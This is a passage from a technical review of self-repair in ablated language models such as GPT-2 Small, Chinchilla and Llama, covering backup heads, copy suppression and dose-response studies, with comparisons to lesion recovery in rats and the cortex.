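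As with repeated silencing, the first trial after a loss helps distinguish a switch from new learning. Whishaw's rats did badly at first and improved later, which suggests learning, but animals can also improve early after a lesion because swelling goes down. To check for this, researchers can keep some animals off the task while they heal and see whether they improve anyway, as Otchy and colleagues did.

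Frozen weights rule out learning a strategy through practice but not a switch, whether within one forward pass or over a longer generated text.

### Exposing a substitution

Software can now track each digit on film as a rat reaches, but *Automated Assessment of Endpoint and Kinematic Features of Skilled Reaching in Rats* observes that most studies do not examine whether an improvement reflects neural recovery or a newly learned way around the impairment. Sometimes the substitution is easy to see. *Functional testing in animal models of spinal cord injury* gives the example of swimming. Healthy rats propel themselves with their hind legs and steer with their forelegs, whereas rats with a recent spinal injury paddle with their forelegs, a change that swimming time alone might not reveal.

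Strategies that differ only in what guides the movement, such as a landmark or a habit, look the same on film. Probe trials can distinguish them, but only if the experimenter has thought of both and can devise a situation in which they lead to different choices. An animal that uses a third strategy may be misclassified as using one of the two.

Researchers can identify an animal's strategy with less guesswork by changing a task's conditions. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) had rats cross an obstacle course. Over repeated trials, rats with motor cortex lesions did as well as intact rats on many measures of movement and cognition. But when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed beneath them, the rats with lesions were clearly impaired.

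Lopes and colleagues conclude that the motor cortex helps the rest of the movement system cope with surprises that demand a fast response. If so, the rats may never have needed it for an ordinary crossing, in which case those with lesions had not switched to another strategy. Alternatively, the rats with lesions may have been crossing by a more rigid method that worked only while the obstacles stayed put. The collapse shows that they had lost an ability that the ordinary trials did not test, but not which explanation is correct. To find out, the researchers would also need to compare how the two groups made their ordinary crossings.

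A preserved score therefore does not show that the mechanism behind it is preserved. The same is true of an ablated network that still gives the right answers, because accuracy does not measure how the network computed them.

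## Ablation experiments that found self-repair in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first known case of self-repair in a language model, after an ablation barely changed the model's score on the name task. In a typical sentence from this task, Mary and John go to a store, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". The model was GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has only 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In the two years after the paper, other researchers found self-repair in larger models, but none of these had more than about 7 billion parameters or dated from later than 2023. The figures below may not hold for today's far larger models.

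### The name task in GPT-2 Small

The correct answer in these sentences is the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples. Wang and colleagues used the gap between the two logits, which averaged 3.56, as their score. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 heads that perform most of the task. Some of these heads detect that John has already appeared, and others pass this information on. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), which Wang and colleagues call name movers, then attend mostly to Mary and copy that name to the output.

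Ablating all three name movers at once should have made the gap between the logits collapse, but it fell by only 5 per cent. The ablation replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

When the researchers measured direct effects again in the ablated network, heads that had contributed little before had become the main contributors. They kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another group and called them backup name movers. In the intact network, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one prefers the wrong name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes only how these heads respond to the ablation.

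Two other heads, the negative name movers, normally lower the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's. After the ablation, one of them, head 7 in layer 10, began to raise it, and the other lowered it less. The drop was therefore only 5 per cent because some heads began to raise the right name's relative logit and because another lowered it less.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test similar to the joint-silencing test used in brains. In a version of the network where only the heads of their circuit still worked, the gap was 2.11 after they ablated the name movers. It fell step by step to 0.81 as they also ablated six of the backup heads. The backups were therefore helping with the task, though they may contribute more or less in an otherwise intact network.

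Even with the backups included, the circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. After one set was removed, the circuit's score differed from the model's by 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original gap. Analysis of the intact network had evidently missed parts of the model that matter once certain heads are gone.

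### Removing whole layers from a Chinchilla model

Wang and colleagues could not say whether compensation was specific to their task. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found it in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, based on the design of DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla models. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer or MLP with its output on a different prompt. They did this with 15 other prompts, one at a time, and averaged the results. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

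McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. On most prompts and at most layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They concede that the name isn't quite accurate, since sometimes only one head grows in importance and the model still loses part of the logit.

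They could not tell whether layer 20 replaced only the lost contribution to the logit or also the information that layer 18 had supplied to other layers. Distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers together.

In the intact model, many later MLPs reduce the top token's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer that had promoted the token was ablated, these MLPs reduced the logit less.

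McGrath and colleagues measured the total response by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. The response was strongest at middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. They also fitted a straight line to predict the response from the ablated layer's direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92 per cent of the variance in the response.

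The 92 per cent measures how predictable the response at layer 23 was, while the 70 per cent measures how much middle layers recovered. If later layers always restored exactly half of what an ablation removed, the line would explain 100 per cent of the variance, even though the other half was still missing.

Ablating layer 23 produced the most predictable compensation in the experiment. Almost all of it came from MLPs that erased less, and hardly any came from growth in other attention layers. Attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

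The pattern did not hold at either end of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and very late layers had few components after them that could respond.

### Two toy models with the same total effect

McGrath and colleagues use two very simple models to show how a later component can cancel the effect of an ablation. Let u be the input and let x be the output of the component to be ablated, which normally equals u. A later component adds f, so the final output is:

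y = x + f

In the erasure model, f = −x. In the self-repair model, f is 0 when x equals u and is u otherwise. (This is a narrower meaning of "self-repair" than usual, since the term generally covers both cases.) With an input of 3, the models give:

| Toy model | x | f | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
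| Self-repair, x ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In both models, the ablation leaves the output unchanged and raises the later component's contribution by 3. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to check whether f was already opposing x in the intact network.

The self-repair model is also more complex. Its later component must get the input by a route that doesn't pass through x and respond differently when x is missing, whereas the erasure component only has to respond to x. A real network can combine both mechanisms, as the Chinchilla model did when attention layer 20 contributed more and the late MLPs erased less.

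### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that one of the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10, normally suppresses a word when earlier layers predict it and it is already in the text. For example, given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

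McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression accounts for by removing everything else the head does and running the model on ordinary web text. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's influence on the model's predictions, measured by how far the probabilities of next words moved when they ablated the head's direct effect. By a stricter measure, based on the size of the change in prediction error at each word, copy suppression explained only 45 per cent.

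The head does the same on the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", and since that name is already in the sentence, the negative heads suppress it. Removing the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the name movers' input to the two negative heads, which then attended almost equally to the two names.

McDougall and colleagues then ablated name movers and added up the resulting changes in every later head's contribution. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total. Because this total is a net change, any heads that changed in the harmful direction would reduce it and make each helpful head's share look larger.

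Most of the rest came from backup heads, which react to the name movers in the opposite way:

| Type of head | When name movers copy a name | Effect of attending to the name | After the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit | Suppresses it less |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit | Copies it more |

It is less clear what keeps the backup heads from copying the name in an intact network. McDougall and colleagues removed the prediction of "Mary" that the name movers add to the residual stream (the part of their output that points towards that name's logit), and most backup heads hardly changed. Some other part of the name movers' output must therefore suppress them, and nobody has identified what it represents. Even for the negative heads, the predicted name explained only part of the response.

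Negative heads also compensate for each other. If a researcher ablates the negative head in layer 10, the prediction it would have suppressed is still in the residual stream when the negative head in layer 11 runs, so the layer 11 head suppresses it more. Ablating only the layer 10 head will therefore understate how much that head normally suppresses the prediction.

### Single heads on ordinary text

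The earlier experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. They used GPT-2 Small and Medium (2019), several sizes of the open research model Pythia (2023), and Meta's Llama-7B (2023). They ran most of these models on a million tokens, replacing the output of one head at a time with its output on an unrelated text.

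All of the models showed self-repair. Removing a head in a later layer often lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect, but on average the logit still fell. The drop was smaller than the direct effect for some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalization can respond to the removal.

Self-repair varied widely around these averages from token to token. When the same head was removed, later components might restore almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on the next, leaving the logit higher than before. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token poorly predicted how far the logit would fall. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar scatter when they removed layers. Rushing and Nanda had guessed that removing a whole layer was too drastic, but the effects of removing single heads turned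 out to be just as unpredictable.

They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this and argue that the apparent repair is an opposing response that was already active before the ablation.

### Anti-erasure in a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda also examined the MLPs' reduced erasure more closely. In their example, an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component that responds to it adds −0.7, so together they raise the logit by 0.3. If a researcher sets the early component's output to zero, the later component's −0.7 disappears too. The logit falls by only 0.3, although the ablated component had a direct effect of 1. By the standard formula, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

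Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires the later component to depend on the early one. If both only responded to some third component, the −0.7 would remain after the ablation and the logit would fall by the full 1.

They traced part of the effect to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP and picked the tokens where that MLP compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose most. In most cases, this neuron lowered the logit in the intact network and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole usually raised the logit, so its total contribution would not have revealed that these neurons were lowering it.

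A few neurons often did much of the repair. The last MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When a head was ablated, the neuron that compensated most replaced at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined, which were the tokens where that head had its largest direct effects.

Singling out the neurons that contribute most to the repair makes it look more concentrated than it is. If thousands of neurons shift slightly up or down at random, the one with the largest upward shift will always seem to be repairing the damage. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the top neurons' contributions can add up to more than the whole repair, because other neurons shift in the opposite direction. They estimate that about 60 per cent of the neurons in the last layer barely change, while the other 40 per cent make small changes that largely cancel out.

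The neurons responsible also vary. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens, so there is no fixed set of repair neurons that switches on whenever a head fails. Different neurons probably erase different predictions, and an ablation affects whichever of them were active on that text.

### Why a network would compensate for damage it never meets

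McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against ablation seems like a waste of parameters, since nobody ablates a language model in everyday use. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models have this protection, some of which could be true together.

Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a possible cause of self-repair. This training method switches off randomly chosen units at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one part. But the Chinchilla model compensated despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. It may still strengthen the effect or explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout than in GPT-2. However, those Pythia models also used separate matrices to read tokens in and to score them at the end, while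 GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

McGrath and colleagues propose that ordinary training might have a similar effect. If a weight update occasionally breaks a component, a network that can work without it will perform better until the component recovers. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. Researchers could test it by saving copies of a model throughout training and checking whether components fail and whether compensation appears afterwards. McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, but they don't explain how this would lead to repair.

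Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that self-repair doesn't seem to benefit induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, or the heads that supply them with the previous token. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-repair protects against broken parts, because if training rewarded robustness, we would expect it to protect such widely used heads. But the observation may not hold up. Gong and colleagues found that their score for likely backups also had some success in predicting which heads compensate for missing induction heads.

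Rushing and Nanda favour another explanation for at least some of the effect, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and many layers each reduce its remaining error. If an early layer fails to make a correction, a later layer can still correct the error.

To see how this would affect an ablation experiment, suppose that the correct token's logit should reach 10 and that each of three layers adds half of what is still missing.

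| Ablated layer | First adds | Second adds | Third adds | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| First | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

The first layer's direct effect is four times the third's, but removing either one lowers the logit by 1.25. No layer is a dedicated backup, and the network doesn't need training on damage to compensate. The neurons that Barrett and colleagues describe compensate in much the same way, by correcting a shared error, but they do it in a loop, while a transformer does it in a single pass through its layers.

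Several findings support this account. When researchers convert the residual stream to logits partway through a model, they often find a rough version of the final answer, which later layers improve. Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup heads move names on ordinary text, so these heads do more than provide backup, and their parameters are probably not wasted. Wang and colleagues had already remarked that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that different parts may look redundant on one narrow task.

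Rushing and Nanda then gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that something between them normally signals to the backup heads that the name has already been copied. In another test, Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output back into its input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, and the drop grew with the amount added, as would be expected if the head does less once its task is complete.

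Other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which is the opposite of what error correction predicts. The hypothesis also can't apply to the whole network. Some tasks depend on a chain of specialised heads, such as those that pass information about the repeated name to the name movers, and a later layer may be unable to redo a step in that chain. The large total effects of early layers in the Chinchilla model are further evidence of this dependence.

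A third proposal is that the ablation itself produces some of the compensation. Ablation creates a combination of activations that perhaps no text could produce, so we may learn little about the network's normal operation from its response. For example, the final normalization's share of the repair follows from the arithmetic of division. Setting outputs to zero is the most artificial form of ablation.

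But self-repair doesn't depend on that choice. Wang and colleagues found it when they replaced outputs with averages, and McGrath and colleagues found it when they used the layer's real outputs from other prompts. These interventions are gentler, although a real output from one prompt may still be impossible in combination with the rest of the model's activity on another. Artificial activations also wouldn't explain why backup heads copy names on ordinary text without any ablation.

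A simpler explanation may be enough for the negative heads. Training heavily penalizes overconfident models when they are wrong, and McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of the layer 10 head changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They caution that what a head does now may not be why it formed. Still, a head could form because it improves the intact network's predictions, without any training pressure to survive damage. The logit it restores after an ablation would then be a side effect. This doesn't explain why the backup heads copy the name more once the name movers are gone.

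## Are backup components recruited or released?

When the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small are removed, the backup heads copy the right name more strongly. The removal may recruit the backup heads, meaning that they were idle and it switched them on. Or it may release them, meaning that the name movers had been suppressing them.

The difference matters for studying intact networks because a component on standby may give no sign of its role until something breaks, whereas a researcher could in principle measure the restraint on a component before any damage. If all compensation is release, a network also needs no special capacity for surviving damage. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on this question. Gong and colleagues search for "dormant" backups that an ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that an ablation activates nothing.

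### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of heads that the researcher already knows to be important, here the three name movers. It ablates every other head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed:

score = effect of ablating the head without the name movers − effect of ablating it with them

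To measure an effect, the researchers take the change in every token's logit and calculate the variance of these changes, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely. This doesn't require knowing the right answer. A constructed example shows why they subtract:

| Constructed example | Effect with name movers | Effect without name movers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head | 0.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
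| Head that always matters | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head that always matters has the largest effect in both conditions, so only the difference picks out the backup.

In GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time. The figure was 66.5 per cent for the best attribution method that used only the intact network, and 75.8 per cent when heads were ranked only by their effect after the removal. This result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score's figure fell to about 40 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

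One weakness of this test is that Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, so the labels and the score come from similar experiments. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list without removing anything. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact network. The score ranked these above other heads 98.3 per cent of the time. The method is less precise at the top of the ranking, where the first eight heads included only four of the eight known backups.

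### Why an intact network can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to any score based only on a head's own behaviour in the intact network. Let q be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are gone. Suppose that head b has an activity of 1, and that the push towards the right answer is:

push = q + (1 − q) × b

With the name movers present, this comes to 1 + 0 × b, so ablating b or slightly raising or lowering its activity changes nothing. A second head, n, also has an activity of 1 but does not appear in the formula. In the intact network, the two heads have the same activity, influence on the output and ablation effect, so any such score must be the same for both. Without the name movers, the push equals b, so it is still 1. Ablating b as well now reduces it to 0, while ablating n still makes no difference.

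The proof shows that a backup can be perfectly hidden, but the backups in GPT-2 Small are not. Together they already favour the right name in the intact network. They also stand out when researchers compare heads with each other, which the proof does not rule out. Without any ablation, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, which placed backups above other heads 93 per cent of the time. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name raised this to 96 per cent, but it requires knowing what a name mover does.

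### What replaces the name movers

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the margin (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They also added up the direct effects of each group of heads on this margin.

| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
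| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The known backup heads roughly tripled their contribution but replaced less than half of the loss. The other heads, which include the two negative name movers, replaced slightly more than the backups did. As a group, these other heads had opposed the right name before the ablation. A large part of the compensation therefore came from heads that stopped opposing the right name, which looks more like release than recruitment.

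Ablating heads in groups confirms that the name movers and backups depend on each other. Ablating the eleven heads one at a time lowers the margin by a total of 0.67, but ablating all eleven together lowers it by 1.30, or 1.9 times as much. Even then, about half of the margin remains and the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one on 71 per cent of prompts, so other components must also contribute.

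Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backups, holding each backup's output at its value in the intact run. The backups were still present but could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been helping. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random figure varied widely.

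Freezing shows that a head's response matters, but not whether the head was recruited or released. The margin falls whether freezing stops a backup from increasing its output or stops a negative head's opposition from weakening. A different method of choosing eight heads, which repeatedly included the negative head in layer 10, gave a larger freezing loss of 1.62.

A head's score can also grow even if its output does not change. Two of the eight backups are in layer 9, alongside two of the name movers and before the third, so removing the name movers does not affect their output. If the network then depends more on these two backups, later components must be the cause. For example, those components may no longer compensate when the two backups are removed.

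### Weaker results for other circuits

GPT-2 Small's name circuit is the only one with documented backups, so elsewhere Gong and colleagues had to test the score indirectly. They removed four groups of heads in GPT-2 Small, using three forms of prompt for each, then froze the remaining heads one at a time to measure how much repair each provided. Heads with higher scores tended to provide more repair in 11 of the 12 tests, but the relationship was weak. The average rank correlation was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement, and only 0.20 for the name movers.

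They also tested eight other models, up to Llama 3.1 8B. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads along with the ten remaining heads that scored highest. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. It did 6.7 times as much on average, or about 3.6 times without one Qwen model where the figure was 22. Simpler ways of choosing the ten heads often worked just as well, and the score did best in only four of the eight models. The test can't show that the ten heads had been compensating, since they might have been important from the start.

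### Ablation as a dose

Comparing only two states, with and without a component, cannot show how a response develops between them, so Ahmad and colleagues vary the disturbance in steps. In their main task, a model gives a verdict of true or false on a statement, and each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. In each of four models, they disturb one or two neurons, called the core, which carry more than half of the signal for the verdict.

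They define the dose as the amount of this signal that remains in a core neuron. Suppose the neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on its false partner. When the model reads the true statement, an activity of 6 is a dose of 1. The midpoint, 4, is a dose of 0 because it favours neither verdict. An activity of 2 is a dose of −1 because the neuron then signals the opposite verdict at full strength.

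Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, though the researcher doesn't choose them. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past full reversal. On the false statement, where the neuron's usual activity is 2, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal. Replacing the output with an average usually gives a dose closer to 0, but for one of GPT-2's name movers, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs.

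At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure how much later units contribute to the verdict. They call these units directions, because each one writes to the residual stream along a fixed vector. Most are single neurons, and the rest are parts of attention heads or patterns calculated from the weights. To measure a direction's contribution, the researchers replace its activity with its activity on the partner statement at the same dose, and see how much of the correct answer's lead disappears. Within the range from −1 to 1, they find that:

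contribution = own + slope × dose

"Own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope measures how the core affects that contribution. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, while one with a positive slope passes the core's signal on, which Ahmad and colleagues call a relay.

Suppose a constructed counterweight has an own value of 0.2 and a slope of −1, and the core contributes an amount equal to the dose.

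| Dose | Core | Counterweight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The full table shows that the unit responds to the core at the same rate throughout and that nothing switches on. A reader who compared only the first and third rows could miss this, because they show the unit going from opposing the answer to supporting it and making up the whole loss.

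### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose directions that raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B, linked to the word "wrong", contributed −2.1 in the intact model and about +1.1 when the core's signal was fully reversed.

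Directions also tended to have larger slopes if their input weights were more closely aligned with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.82 across the four models. This supports the view that the interaction exists before any ablation. But the alignment predicted the directions' effects in the intact model about as well, so it is not specific to compensation.

To test whether the response changed linearly with dose, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The line accounted for between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. It would usually have fitted much worse if the response had stayed flat and then jumped.

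A curve through the same three points fitted better, though, with about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the true responses bend slightly. Most level off beyond full reversal, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their line past that point. A direction counted among the 68 if its slope was not zero, so the count doesn't measure straightness. One Mistral neuron qualified even though its line predicted the new doses no better than the neuron's average did.

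Averaging could also hide abrupt switching. Each point combines hundreds of statement pairs, and if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, the average would still rise smoothly. The fits are therefore good evidence that the response is graded on average, but weaker evidence that it is graded on a single prompt.

### The dose test on GPT-2's name circuit

Ahmad and colleagues ran a second test on GPT-2 Small, using the two name movers in layer 9 as the core. Each pair was the same sentence with the two names swapped, so the dose controlled how strongly the name movers favoured one name over the other. Ten heads in the known circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

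Most of this result comes from one head, the layer 10 negative head that performs copy suppression. Its slope was −0.89, while the next largest was −0.13. The layer 11 negative head's response fell and then rose, so a line did not fit it. When the researchers controlled the layer 10 negative head together with the core, the layer 11 head's response became nearly straight and almost four times as steep. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the two negative heads compensate for each other.

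The sample is only ten heads, and the count of seven changes with the method. Two of the seven no longer qualify if the fit leaves out the measurement from the intact model, while all ten qualify under another way of choosing the baseline. The larger models provide more directions, but only for true-or-false verdicts that the researchers read at a single token. Neither experiment shows how compensation works when a model writes a longer answer.

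### Do the two accounts conflict?

The disagreement is partly about words. A frozen network's weights determine all its responses in advance, including any switch to a backup, so showing that a mechanism existed before the ablation doesn't settle whether the backup was recruited or released. The response to a small loss is more informative. A recruited component would stay idle until most of the signal had gone, whereas a released one would respond slightly as soon as any of it was lost.

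Gong and colleagues have data on this because they also weakened the name movers in steps:

| Share of name movers' output removed | Size of backups' output, relative to intact | Extra margin lost if one backup is ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise in almost equal steps from the start, with no sign of a reserve that stays inactive until a failure. Because the measures are averages over the backups, a few backups that switch on at different thresholds could in theory produce the same pattern. Although the study calls its backups dormant, its results are some of the best evidence for a graded interaction.

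Even the hidden backup in Gong and colleagues' proof fits the dose law. It contributes 1 − q, which is a line with an own value of 1 and a slope of −1 if q can take values between 0 and 1. It is a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, although it never opposes the right answer. A counterweight opposes changes in the core's signal. While the network is intact, it may support the answer, oppose it or contribute nothing.

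Joint ablation does not distinguish the accounts either. In the constructed example, removing the core's signal leaves the total unchanged at 0.2, and removing only the counterweight raises it to 1. Adding the two effects predicts a rise of 0.8 when both are removed, but the total falls to 0. Joint removal is therefore worse than the separate removals predict, as in GPT-2, even though the counterweight responds linearly.

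The methods pick out different components. In the example, the counterweight's effect changes from −0.8 to 0.2 when the core's signal disappears. This change makes up the whole loss, but Gong and colleagues' score for the counterweight would be negative because the size of its effect has fallen. Their method finds components that the network comes to depend on more, and can miss an opposing component whose effect merely disappears.

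The results for head 6 in layer 10 differ in a way that definitions alone don't explain. Gong and colleagues use this head as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. This may be because Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover intact. Another possible reason is that their doses change which name the core favours but preserve whatever the core's output has in common across the two sentences. If part of that shared output signals that a name has already been copied, changing the dose preserves the signal, while deleting the heads removes it.

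This explanation is plausible because McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads hardly respond when only the predicted name is lost. It would also explain why the backups' slopes are much smaller than that of the layer 10 negative head, which responds to the predicted name. Testing it would require changing the shared part of the output in steps and measuring whether the backups respond in proportion.

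Current evidence suggests that most compensating components in these experiments are released gradually from an interaction that is already active. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains all self-repair, but their experiments don't support such a broad claim. They studied few tasks, and their doses may not affect the signal that restrains the backups. The final normalization also restores part of the logit after a deletion.

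### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

If components counteract each other in the intact network, researchers should be able to detect this without ablating anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

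In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. If one layer adds a vector of length 10 and the next adds another of length 10 with a similarity of −0.2, the second layer cancels 2 of the 10 units that the first one added. If the second layer does this in response to the first, ablating the first layer also removes the correction, and the stream loses only 8 units in that direction.

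Patrawala and colleagues report that when they altered the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, as the dose law predicts. Models learn this opposition between layers during training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5 per cent of its training, had begun to appear by 21 per cent and then grew stronger. The researchers suggest that a layer may add candidate features and the next layer may remove those that don't fit the context.

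However, they found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model with the best-documented self-repair, or in Microsoft's Phi models. Correction between adjacent layers therefore can't be necessary for self-repair. It might still contribute to self-repair in the other five families, but opposing vectors in the residual stream don't necessarily affect the logit of the correct token.

Components in GPT-2 can still oppose each other even though the model lacks the broader pattern. An average over whole layers and about 100,000 tokens can easily miss a single head that suppresses particular words, such as the layer 10 negative head. Patrawala and colleagues think that dropout may explain why GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern. If so, dropout would discourage this kind of correction, even though Wang and colleagues had proposed dropout as a cause of backup heads.

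### Release compared with unmasking in the cortex

The backup heads resemble the cortical neurons that respond to new areas of skin within minutes of an amputation. Like those neurons, a backup head already receives the input it needs, but something suppresses it until the loss. The negative heads are more like inhibitory neurons, since the name movers drive them. Neither the brain nor the network has to change its synapses or weights to respond.

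Because neurons have firing thresholds, a gradual release from inhibition in the cortex can look abrupt. In the earlier example, a touch on the wrist gave a neuron in the thumb's territory 4 units of excitation and 3 of inhibition, and the neuron needed a net input above 2 to fire. If the inhibition declined gradually, an electrode would record no spikes until the inhibition fell below 2. A sudden new response in a recording of spikes is therefore poor evidence that the brain has recruited a reserve. In GPT-2, by contrast, the backups' output grew measurably with the first quarter of the loss.

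The released responses also differ in usefulness. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the text still contains the right name, so the backup heads can supply it and restore much of the transformer's performance. An amputated thumb no longer sends a signal, so unmasking in the cortex has brought little demonstrable benefit to touch. Barrett and colleagues' model is a closer biological match, because in it the release of the surviving neurons is itself the compensation.

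In the brain, the release may not last. The enlarged receptive fields in the flying fox shrank within a week, whereas a frozen network responds the same way every time it runs on the same text with the same ablation. Testing whether an unmasked response matters is also much harder in a brain. Gong and colleagues could hold the backups at their earlier output while everything else responded to the loss. To do the same, a physiologist would have to hold many neurons at the firing rates they would have had without the injury, while leaving the cells around them free to change.

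## Attribution methods that allow for compensation

Gong and colleagues' score for backup heads works only if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first. Without that knowledge, researchers usually estimate how important each component is, which is called attribution, and study the highest-ranked ones. Compensation can distort this ranking. A main component can look unimportant because its substitute covers for it, and the substitute can look unimportant because the main component is still working.

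### An OR gate

Suppose a later unit in a network switches on when at least one of two heads, A and B, is active.

| Constructed example | Unit's output |
|---|---|
| Both heads active | 1 |
| A removed | 1 |
| B removed | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 |

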